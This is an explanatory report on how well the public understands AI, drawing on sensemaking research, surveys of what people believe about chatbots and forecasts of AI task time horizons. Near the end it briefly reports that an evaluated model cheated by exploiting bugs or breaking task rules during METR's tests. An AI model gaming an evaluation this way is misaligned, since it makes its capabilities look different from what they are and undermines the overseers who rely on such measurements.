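# Can Public Understanding Keep Up with AI? Collective Sensemaking and the Information Environment

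## What would it mean for the public to keep up with AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is technology that performs tasks people associate with human thought, such as writing, reasoning, recognising images and programming computers. Its best-known products are chatbots, which run on large language models. These programs learn patterns from huge quantities of text and use them to produce new text. Companies release new models every few months. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and they can often do things that those of a year earlier could not. Few people read the technical papers that describe these changes. Most learn about them from the news, social media, chatbots and using AI themselves at home or at work.

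Public understanding of AI is what people outside the field believe about it, and how accurate those beliefs are. People act on these beliefs when they choose a career, vote, or decide whether to follow a chatbot's medical advice. It is hard to say whether the public can "keep up" because the phrase covers several abilities, and a person can have one without the others.

### How people work out what is happening

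Sensemaking is how people work out together what is happening from incomplete and conflicting information. Karl Weick, the American organisational psychologist who made the idea well known, describes it as a loop in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (2020). People meet a changing stream of events that nobody has labelled yet, form hunches about it, put the hunches into words and act on those words. Their actions change the events, and the loop begins again.

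Weick held that people in this loop look for a plausible account, not necessarily an accurate one. *Misleading Ourselves* (Prochaska, Vera et al., 2024) explains his reason: people can hardly ever tell during an event whether their impression of it will prove correct. So they settle for a story good enough to act on, and they take cues from one another. In Weick's best-known case, the Mann Gulch wildfire, firefighters took the danger less seriously after learning that colleagues had stopped to eat dinner. People also prefer stories that disturb their existing beliefs as little as possible. Weick cites the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers and engineers came to treat anomalies as routine when they should have read them as warnings. If that preference is general, people will be slow to notice when any technology changes quickly, even when nobody is trying to mislead them.

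Kate Starbird, who studies crises and social media at the University of Washington, has applied the idea to rumours. According to Pistorius (2026), in *From online rumors to participatory disinformation*, one of the first major studies by Starbird's team looked at Twitter after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Many users were trying in good faith to piece together what had happened, and some crowds reached false conclusions; they named suspects who were innocent. Starbird treats rumours as a by-product of sensemaking, and they can turn out to be true. In *Rumors Have Rules* (2023), Emma Spiro and Starbird return to a "basic law" that Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed in 1946:

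strength of a rumour ∝ importance to the listener × ambiguity of the evidence

A rumour needs both importance and ambiguity, since the two terms multiply. Hardly anyone passes on rumours about a trivial matter, or about one that everybody considers settled. AI news scores high on both because it concerns people's jobs and safety, and the evidence is technical and often disputed.

Facts alone do not settle such disputes, because people interpret facts through frames, the stories and mental models they use to decide what a fact means. In Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2020, voters correctly noticed that Sharpie pens bled through their ballots. Many people online concluded that someone was sabotaging conservative votes, but the county had designed the ballots for those pens. Prochaska and colleagues trace the error to a story of election fraud that people had already absorbed. The same can happen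 with AI, for example when a chatbot invents a court case. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a broken search engine concludes that it is useless, while someone who thinks of it as a quick but careless assistant concludes that its work needs checking. A fact-checker would have nothing to correct, because both people have the facts right.

AI is a harder case than Starbird's crises in one respect. Once police catch the bomber or officials count the ballots, people have a settled account to converge on. With AI, the next model often arrives before people have agreed about the last one.

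### From the single person to the society

All this happens in an information environment, which consists of the channels, institutions and tools people use to receive, check and pass on information. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, wants the United Kingdom to treat that environment as critical democratic infrastructure, because the public's resilience cannot depend entirely on individuals navigating it alone.

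Epistemic security ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge") is a society's ability to produce, share and act on reliable information, including in a crisis. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines the term defensively, as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. It warns that people can now interfere with these processes more easily, whether deliberately or through well-meant mistakes; that abundant information spreads attention thin; that closed communities form quickly and reject whatever challenges them; and that new technology makes it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust.

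Elizabeth Seger returned to the subject in January 2026 in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, written for the British think tank Demos, which defines epistemic security as a society's collective ability to "yield and deal in" trustworthy information. An accompanying article, *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026), uses the English town of Southport as an example. After an act of violence there in July 2024, official information came late, fabricated stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime, and riots followed. Most of the Demos analysis, including its seven areas for government action, comes from a workshop in which 30 experts worked through four imaginary crises. Such an exercise can show how a breakdown might unfold, but not how likely one is.

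The public can also be wrong about AI without any crisis or lies. The Global Forum for Media Development's *Epistemic security* distinguishes the quality of content from the stability of the system by which a society knows things. An article about what chatbots cannot do may be accurate when it is written but false two years later, when people are still sharing it. A society could get rid of every deliberate falsehood about AI and still have a badly outdated picture of it.

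AI literacy is the individual part of keeping up with AI. It means understanding what AI is, how it works, what it can and cannot do, and how it is changing. Unlike the ability to read, this knowledge goes out of date. Someone who learned the limits of chatbots in 2023, even thoroughly, now believes several things that are no longer true.

### Four things to know

"Understanding AI" is too broad to measure. It becomes manageable once it is split into four questions:

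1. What does AI do now? This includes how it works, in outline, and where it fails.
2. How fast is it improving?
3. What risks does it carry?
4. Whom should one believe about the first three?

A person can answer one of these questions well and another badly. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may know its present strengths well but have no idea how it compares with last year's. Another may have followed the trend closely but reached an absurd conclusion by assuming it would continue in a straight line. A third may be right that AI is dangerous, but for a reason taken from a film. Someone who knows almost nothing about AI can do quite well on the other questions by giving a good answer to the fourth. A survey question about whether people "understand AI" combines all of these into one.

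Two measures apply across the list. The first is lag, the time between a change in AI and the point at which most people's beliefs reflect it. Suppose that in January a model first becomes able to do a job that takes a skilled person one hour, and that it takes until the following January for most adults to realise this. The lag is twelve months. If the length of job that AI can do doubles every six months, AI can do four-hour jobs by the time the public learns about the one-hour job. If it doubles every three months, AI can do sixteen-hour jobs by then. So a lag that used to be harmless can become serious if AI starts to improve faster, even if the lag itself stays the same.

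Public beliefs can lag behind events. *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, by the American journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), describes an island where English, French and German residents lived together in 1914. A mail steamer came once every sixty days, and the residents went on behaving as friends for more than six weeks after their countries went to war, until the steamer brought the news in mid-September. Lippmann adds that most Europeans had a similar interval, though it may have lasted only days or hours. Beliefs can also run ahead of events. In 1918 people celebrated the end of the war five days before the real armistice, and several thousand soldiers died in those five days. A public that credits AI with abilities it does not yet have is also failing to keep up, even if AI later gains those abilities.

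The other measure is calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they turn out to be right. Suppose a person makes twenty predictions about AI and is 90 per cent sure of each. If the person is well calibrated, about eighteen will come true. If only twelve do, the person was badly overconfident. A second person who makes the same predictions with 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, because twelve is 60 per cent of twenty. Calibration makes ignorance less dangerous, because the second person, who knows no more about AI than the first, is much more likely to look something up or to change course when the evidence changes. It does not make up for ignorance, since anyone can be calibrated on yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and claiming 50 per cent confidence.

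### How much does a public need to know?

Keeping up with AI may not require very much of the public. Lippmann thought the real environment "too big, too complex, and too fleeting" for anyone to know directly. People therefore respond to a simplified picture of it, a "pseudo-environment", but their actions have consequences in the real one. *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat* (Schudson, 2008) shows that later writers often misread this as contempt for ordinary voters. Lippmann was criticizing the idea of an "omnicompetent" citizen with an informed view on everything. Because time and attention are limited, everyone, however intelligent, is an outsider on most subjects, as a surgeon is on AI.

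Lippmann proposed that experts supply facts to officials, much as the US Census Bureau does, and that the officials make the decisions. The public would step in now and then, mainly at elections, to say yes or no. On this view, hardly anyone needs to keep up with AI as long as the right officials do.

The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but objected to his remedy. Schudson points out that the two never really debated: Dewey reviewed Lippmann's books favourably and then replied in lectures that became *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), and Lippmann did not respond. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy*, Dewey believed that the position of the wise few tends to distort their view of the public interest, and that inquiry is a social activity in which people depend on one another to test their findings. He wrote in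 *The Public and Its Problems* that if the masses have no chance to tell the experts what they need, government by experts can only be "an oligarchy managed in the interest of the few". He thought the public most needed better methods and conditions of debate.

Dewey seems to have the stronger point about AI in one respect, which is that citizens can't leave it entirely to experts. They can leave nuclear reactors to engineers and regulators because most of them never operate one. Many of them do use AI, and they make decisions about it that no official can make for them, such as whether to let a child confide in a chatbot. They are also the first to find out how it affects their work. But Lippmann was surely right that they won't keep up with AI by studying the technology in depth.

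Most people deal with complicated subjects by relying on a division of intellectual labour. Each person learns a few things well and takes the rest on trust. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that this is rational, because a layperson who has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for a belief also has good reason to hold it, even without being able to follow the argument. On this account, the fourth question matters most.

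Relying on experts works only if laypeople can identify the experts and the experts are up to date. In 1954 drivers in Washington state began to find pits in their windscreens, and some blamed fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. The pits were real, but people had never looked for them before. Scientists and local authorities rejected the fallout theory, and the rumour soon died. Spiro and Starbird suggest this was probably because the public had high trust in both groups. Such rumours may not die so quickly when laypeople no longer agree about who is an authority. In *Misinformation as strategy*, Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue that some actors now spread misinformation partly to weaken shared standards of truth, not only to convince people of a particular falsehood.

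Identifying experts on AI is hard even when nobody is trying to mislead the public. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 2001 that laypeople look at credentials, agreement among experts, possible bias and past record. With AI, these clues often conflict. The people who know most about a frontier model usually work for the company that sells it, while independent critics may never have seen how the company built it.

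In most fields, an expert's knowledge stays current without effort. A geologist who stopped reading ten years ago is still right about nearly everything a layperson would ask. But a computer science professor with excellent credentials who last tested a chatbot in 2023 may be wrong about what chatbots can do today. A layperson who follows the usual advice to trust credentialed experts can therefore end up with an outdated picture of AI.

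### Why speed makes this a special case

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are plain, businesses, laws and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Cars are a typical example. When the problems caused by traffic became obvious, people had already built suburbs where residents needed to drive. Writers on AI policy call a similar problem the evidence dilemma.

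Between those two points, people can see the effects and still do something about them, but the public's lag uses up part of that period. A two-year lag leaves eighteen years for argument and correction if the period lasts twenty years, but only one if it lasts three. Nobody knows how long the period is for AI, and it surely differs from one use to another. But the faster a technology spreads, the less delay a society can tolerate, so a level of public understanding that was good enough for cars may not be good enough for AI.

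### How to judge the evidence

A fair test of the first question compares people's answers with what AI could do on the day they answered. Researchers can take the correct answers from documented use or from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare AI models. An answer that was correct two years earlier but is now outdated counts as wrong, and people get no credit for feeling well informed.

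The best evidence on the second question comes from comparing people's predictions with what then happened. Overestimates and underestimates both count as errors, and the comparison should cover how confident people were as well as how accurate they were.

Understanding of risk is harder to assess because experts disagree about the largest dangers. It would be wrong to judge people as uninformed because they are more or less worried than a given expert. Researchers can check whether people can tell one risk from another, have some idea how each harm would come about, and adjust their concern when the evidence changes. People who do none of these things don't understand the risks, whether they are worried or calm.

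When people decide whom to believe about AI, keeping up means trusting sources with good, recent records more than sources that have been wrong. Someone who trusts every expert, or none, does not meet this standard.

A society can pass these tests even if many of its citizens know little about AI, as long as they rely on journalists, officials and acquaintances who know more, and the news reaches them in time to act on it.

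## What do people know about how AI works and what it does now?

Almost every American adult has heard of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 48 per cent said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI and another 48 per cent said "a little". The share answering "a lot" had risen by about seven percentage points a year, from 26 per cent in 2022 to 47 per cent in 2025.

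Awareness seems to have levelled off after the share grew by seven points every year, but these figures can't confirm it, because Pew also dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026. A small change in wording can move answers by several points. Pew also found that the share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28 per cent in August 2024 to 44 per cent in February 2026. Awareness has grown outside the United States too. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people across several countries who had heard of at least one of 13 AI tools rose from 78 per cent in 2024 to 90 per cent in 2025.

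People can hear a lot about AI, for example by scrolling past headlines, without knowing anything about it. They also think of different technologies when they hear the word. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots, 8 per cent named robots or science fiction (including *The Terminator*), 7 per cent named images and videos, and 3 per cent named search engines. This complicates every survey about "AI", because two people who give the same answer may be talking about different technologies.

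### What happens when a chatbot answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" gets nearly all the probability, while after "My favourite colour is", several tokens share it. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is finished. The probabilities come from training, during which a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model predicts a huge collection of existing text well.

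The model does not fetch a stored answer at any point in this loop, and it can continue a text with false statements as smoothly as with true ones. If its training text contained little about a subject, the most plausible continuation may be an invented date or court case. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults how they thought AI worked. Punya Mishra's blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the survey's public data. It found that 86 per cent knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Only 39 per cent chose the best answer about how chatbots learn to write, which was that the AI read huge amounts of text. Another 33 per cent thought that programmers had written down rules for it, and 23 per cent thought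 that people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

The next question was what a chatbot does when somebody asks it something:

| Answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes the question to a human, who writes the answer | 6% |

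The database answer is wrong but understandable. Most people had used search engines for years before they first used a chatbot, and the two look much alike to users.

These figures don't show whether people who picture a database trust chatbots too much. Mishra worries that they will, because they will assume that the answers are verified facts, but a person can picture a database and also believe that it is full of mistakes. To find out, researchers have to ask about the mistakes directly.

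### Most people know that chatbots get things wrong

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison did this in October 2025. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 US adults how far they agreed with a series of statements about AI, five of which have a right answer:

| Statement | Right response | Right | Neither | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
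| AI may give a wrong answer when asked for a fact | Agree | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| A definitive answer from an AI might still be wrong | Agree | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| An AI with an internet connection never makes things up | Disagree | 68% | 24% | 9% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI always tells the truth | Disagree | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way | Disagree | 49% | 36% | 15% |

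These are good results for a technology that most people had first encountered less than three years earlier. Very few people believed that AI was infallible. They did worst on questions about the causes of errors. About half did not reject the idea that AI makes things up only when someone misuses it, and nearly as many did not reject the idea that a good enough prompt guarantees the truth. Both ideas attribute errors to the user, so a person who holds them may know that chatbots make mistakes and still expect to avoid those mistakes by prompting well.

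Part of the difference may come from the format. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which helps them on the first two statements and hurts them on the rest. Words such as "always", "never" and "only" also give a hint to anyone who has taken many tests. But another survey had a similar result. According to *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70 per cent of a representative sample of 1,503 Americans said in May 2025 that generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, makes mistakes at least sometimes.

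Fewer people know the word for these mistakes. In the Wisconsin survey, 66 per cent knew that AI can get facts wrong, but only 47 per cent had heard people say that it can "hallucinate" or make things up, and only 40 per cent said they knew what people meant by it. At least 26 per cent therefore knew about the behaviour without claiming to know the term. In the Searchlight data, 51 per cent picked the right meaning of "hallucination" from a list, while 21 per cent thought that the AI creates images in its mind and 18 per cent that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Only 28 per cent chose next-word prediction as the way a chatbot produces its answers, so at least 23 per cent could identify what a hallucination is but not how those answers are produced.

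This is probably because people can observe the behaviour themselves. In the Wisconsin survey, 53 per cent said they had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real. But people can't see AI calculating probabilities, and they have to learn the jargon term "hallucination" from someone else.

For many purposes, people who know how AI behaves don't need to know how it works. Someone who checks a chatbot's claims before relying on them is doing the right thing, however they think it works. But understanding the mechanism helps people guess where the errors will be. If you know that a model produces likely-looking text, you will expect more errors about an obscure local politician than about Napoleon, and you won't take a neatly formatted reference as a sign that the book exists. A person who knows only that "AI can be wrong" has to be equally suspicious of everything, which is tiring,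 and many will probably give up.

But knowing how a chatbot works can also mislead people about what it can do. People who learn that it "just predicts the next word" sometimes conclude that it can't do mathematics or write a working program. They would learn more about its abilities by using it.

### Using AI does not reliably bring understanding

It seems natural to assume that the public will come to understand AI by using it. The evidence for this is poor.

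The best recent figures come from a survey of 5,154 US adults conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026 and described in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48 per cent right on average. People who used AI every day did about as well, at 49 per cent, but 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 per cent of all adults. Daily users made up 27 per cent of the sample, so these figures imply that only about half of the other respondents said they understood the basics.

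Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concludes that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". It is hard to prove with a survey of this kind that use increases confidence, because people who are already comfortable with technology may take up AI sooner. The change over time does fit Ognyanova's reading. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 per cent, and the share who said they understood the basics rose from 50 to 59 per cent. The sample consisted of online volunteers, weighted to resemble the population, so a gap of thirty points is meaningful but a difference of one or two is not.

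Other surveys show much the same. In the Searchlight data, 27 per cent of regular users chose next-word prediction, compared with 28 per cent of all respondents, and 44 per cent of regular users chose the database. Non-users and users did about equally well at saying what a hallucination is, at 52 and 49 per cent. Frequent users did better on one question, about how AI learns to write.

The polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans on 7 April what LLM stands for. Only 34 per cent knew it was "large language model", and 48 per cent weren't sure. Among people who used AI daily, 41 per cent knew, but they made up only 18 per cent of the sample, or about 180 people, so the margin of error on their result is around seven points and their lead could be due to chance. The difference by age was much larger, with 60 per cent of Generation Z answering correctly and 18 per cent of baby boomers.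 Education seems to matter too. College graduates did better on the Searchlight question about how AI learns, and Schumann reports that in the Rutgers group's survey of late 2024, people with more income and education knew more about AI.

Practice teaches chatbot users little because they often get no signal that an answer is wrong. A cook can taste when a meal has turned out badly, but a wrong answer that sounds right teaches a user nothing unless they check it or already know better. Users do learn which requests tend to produce something useful. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 Americans, suggests that people can also be competent at using these tools while unaware of the potentially harmful ways companies develop them.

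### What people think AI can do

People can also be right or wrong about AI's abilities, and here the surveys are thinner. The most useful one is YouGov's (2026) poll of 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April. It listed 22 kinds of work and asked how capable AI "is now" compared with people who do them professionally. Each respondent rated 15 of the 22, so about 750 people answered on each. These are some of the results:

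| Kind of work | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 20% | 19% | 14% |
| Creating software | 34% | 20% | 24% | 23% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 17% | 39% | 19% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 21% | 38% | 18% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 16% | 54% | 16% |
| Writing novels | 13% | 20% | 51% | 17% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 10% | 57% | 23% |

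The public ranked AI's abilities in a reasonable order. People rated it highest at translation and programming, where it had made obvious progress, and lowest at work that calls for moral judgement. But they disagreed widely about how good it was. On software, 12 per cent thought AI was much better than professionals, 12 per cent thought it was much worse, and the rest were spread across the answers in between.

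The software row is also the easiest to check. By that spring, coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision) could finish many tasks that take a professional several hours. They still failed at some jobs that an experienced engineer could do, so "somewhat worse" was a defensible answer for large projects, but "much worse" was not defensible for most programming. People who chose "much worse" may have been remembering an older model, or may never have seen AI write a program.

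Most of the other rows have no agreed right answer. "Diagnosing medical conditions" could mean naming a disease from a written description, which suits a chatbot, or examining a patient, which it can't do. The comparison with "people who do these things professionally" could mean the average doctor or the best one. None of these surveys compared people's expectations for a specific task, such as finding the fault in a given program, with how a frontier model did on it that same week.

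Outside the United States, the big surveys mostly ask people to rate their own knowledge of AI. Ipsos, a polling company whose results appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), asks people in many countries whether they agree that they have "a good understanding" of what AI is. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) also relies on self-reported knowledge. The Rutgers result is a reason to be wary of ranking countries by these ratings. People in a country with high scores may know more about AI, or they may use it more and feel more confident about it.

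Interviews avoid this problem but cover far fewer people. For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed people in the United States and India about how they get information. Interviewees in both countries lacked words for what a chatbot does and used human ones instead, such as "thinking" and "reading", which CNTI regards as inaccurate. They didn't volunteer the database theory that nearly half of Searchlight's respondents chose from a list of four. Many of those respondents may have had no theory before they saw the list.

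### How a test can get the public wrong

That possibility affects most of the figures above. In May 2023 the Pew Research Center gave 5,101 US adults a multiple-choice quiz on digital subjects. Asked how large language models produce answers, 32 per cent correctly chose the option that they use word patterns and relationships learned from text on the internet. Another 53 per cent said they weren't sure, which leaves about 15 per cent who chose a wrong answer or none. In the Searchlight data two years later, 28 per cent were right and 72 per cent were wrong.

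The four Searchlight answers add up to 100 per cent, with no "not sure" among them, so people without an opinion probably chose whatever sounded best. The question therefore mixes people who know that they don't know with people who are convinced that there's a database, although the first group is better calibrated. The results don't justify concluding that the misinformed share of the public grew nearly fivefold.

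Guessing also makes scores hard to interpret. Random guessing on a true-or-false test gets half the answers right on average, so the Rutgers average of 48 per cent would be slightly worse than chance if respondents had to choose "accurate" or "inaccurate" every time. If they could also answer "not sure", the same average could come from people who got 48 per cent right, got 20 per cent wrong and admitted they didn't know the rest, which would be a respectable result. The university's announcement doesn't mention a "not sure" option. Without knowing whether there was one, it's safer to rely on the comparison between daily users and everyone else, because both groups took the same test.

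From 13 to 15 July 2021, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research institute in Seattle, asked 1,547 US adults to answer "true", "false" or "don't know" to twenty statements about AI. Only 16 per cent passed, the technology news site GeekWire reported on 8 December 2021, and the institute's researchers concluded that most Americans were "AI illiterate". Accounts differ on whether passing took 12 or 13 correct answers. Someone guessing "true" or "false" at random would have passed about 25 per cent of the time if it took 12 and about 13 per cent if it took 13, so the public did either worse than chance or slightly better. Many people gave answers that the institute marked wrong, but the scoring also favoured guessing over admitting ignorance, because a blind guess had an even chance of earning a mark and a "don't know" could never earn one.

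The test's answers are now out of date. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that 79 per cent of respondents believed AI could write basic software programs by itself and 64 per cent thought it could transcribe conversations as well as an adult. The institute marked both answers wrong, but less than two years later chatbots were writing such programs on request. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, *America needs AI literacy now* (DeCario, 2023) still counted it as a mistake that 70 per cent of people thought of AI as a single program able to do a broad range of tasks. It described AI programs as "savants" that can do only narrow, well-specified tasks. Anyone who memorised the test's answers would now be wrong about what AI does. Many of those who failed have turned out to be right, but this doesn't show much foresight, since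 most had probably overestimated the AI of 2021.

Some of the answers were open to dispute even in 2021. One statement was about whether AI could analyse chest X-rays as well as a radiologist. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, leaned towards "don't know". He had worked on a system that matched radiologists in the laboratory, but knew that such systems often do worse in hospitals.

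The Searchlight question is becoming outdated too, because many chatbots now search the web. The program sends a query to a search engine and adds the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them token by token. So a person who says that a chatbot "looks things up" is describing something many chatbots do, although there is still no database of exact answers and the model can still misread the pages. Quinnipiac University (2025) published a poll in April with a warning from Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist there, that models such as ChatGPT are "text generators, not search engines". That describes the model on its own well, but it leaves out the web search in the product that most people use.

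The answer "Guessing what words should come next" is also flawed. After a model learns to predict text, companies train it further using people's ratings of answers and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Many models also write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. It is accurate to say that a model produces each token from probabilities, but this explains little about how it arrives at an answer. Some of the best-informed respondents may have disliked the word "guessing" and chosen another answer.

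YouGov's question about what the letters LLM stand for will never go out of date, but only because it tests little that matters. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist whom YouGov interviewed about the result, pointed out that people don't need to know what the letters stand for to use an LLM or understand its purpose. Respondents can also look up the answer in seconds or get it from a chatbot, despite being asked not to.

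The Wisconsin statements will stay accurate longer. "AI may give a wrong answer" will be true as long as AI makes any mistakes. But because it is true whether AI makes many mistakes or few, a person who expects one answer in two to be wrong and a person who expects one in a thousand would both agree with it, and they should use a chatbot very differently. Researchers could learn more by asking people how many of a hundred questions on a given topic, such as the dosage of common medicines, they expect a current model to get wrong, and then testing the model on those questions. Comparing their estimates with the model's results would show whether people still picture the chatbot they first tried in 2023.

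## Do people see how fast AI is improving?

The American public expects AI to keep improving, but much more slowly than specialists do. The specialists have also predicted less progress than occurred on most of the AI benchmarks whose results are now known.

The most systematic record of these expectations is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, started it in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. The institute regularly asks three groups for forecasts about AI with specific numbers and dates. About 340 participants are experts: computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. Another 60 are superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The third group is about 1,400 members of the US public, weighted to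 resemble the country. Many of them had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so they probably follow the news more closely than most Americans.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question asked when an AI model would first succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Another asked how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. The record when the survey opened was an hour and a half. The median answers were:

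| Group | Longest tasks by end of 2026 | Eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

All the groups expected the record to double or slightly more over the next eight months. They expected progress to slow after that, but disagreed about how much. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. Taken together, the public's two median answers imply that the first doubling takes eight months and each later one takes about seven years. For the experts, each later doubling takes around three years. The median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other, so perhaps nobody holds exactly these views, but such a slowdown would be a drastic break with the past.

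### What a time horizon measures

Both questions use the "time horizon", which is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experienced professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead. An AI model then attempts each task six times. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

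chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter, often much shorter. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent.

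Horizons have grown exponentially, which means that they double at fairly regular intervals instead of rising by a fixed amount. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On 8 May 2026, three days before the LEAP survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The distance from there to eight hours is

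log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings

That takes about 5.5 months (until late October 2026) at a doubling time of four months, or about 9.6 months (until late February 2027) at seven months. The experts' median date is more than two years later than the February 2027 date, and the public's is about ten years later.

### What the graph does not measure

People often misread METR's famous graph of these horizons. METR says that models are usually several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours. Nearly all the tasks involve computing, so the graph doesn't show that the AI can do half of everything people do in two hours. The AI also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. Among tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on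 the rest.

The doubling causes confusion too. Coast FM told its readers in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The length of the tasks doubled, and nobody knows how to say that a model is twice as good. Equal proportional increases in length also aren't equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

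The exact time horizons are also uncertain. In METR's January task set, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and by May METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) also reported in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs or breaking the task's rules.

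These errors have a fairly small effect on the dates of milestones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time stayed within 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. If horizons double every four months, an error that large moves the date of a milestone by about five months, far less than the nine-year gap between the superforecasters and the public.

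A more serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, while real work depends on conversations, half-remembered decisions and other people's code. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extending METR's trend to the best models of 1 September gives an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for real research work and 177 times Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about twelve minutes and nine minutes.

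Real work includes tasks that are vague or perhaps impossible, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the AI. But METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks. The graph is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at well-defined computer work. It doesn't show when AI will reliably do a day of office work, and some members of the public may have been thinking of something like that when they answered 2037.

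### What has happened to the forecasts since

The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was three hours. Mythos Preview passed it after eighteen days, while the survey was still open. The same model came within half an hour of the other two groups' medians with more than seven months of the year left.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the new tasks include some that take humans far longer than the old ones and some that call for judgement. Models did poorly on the judgement tasks. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

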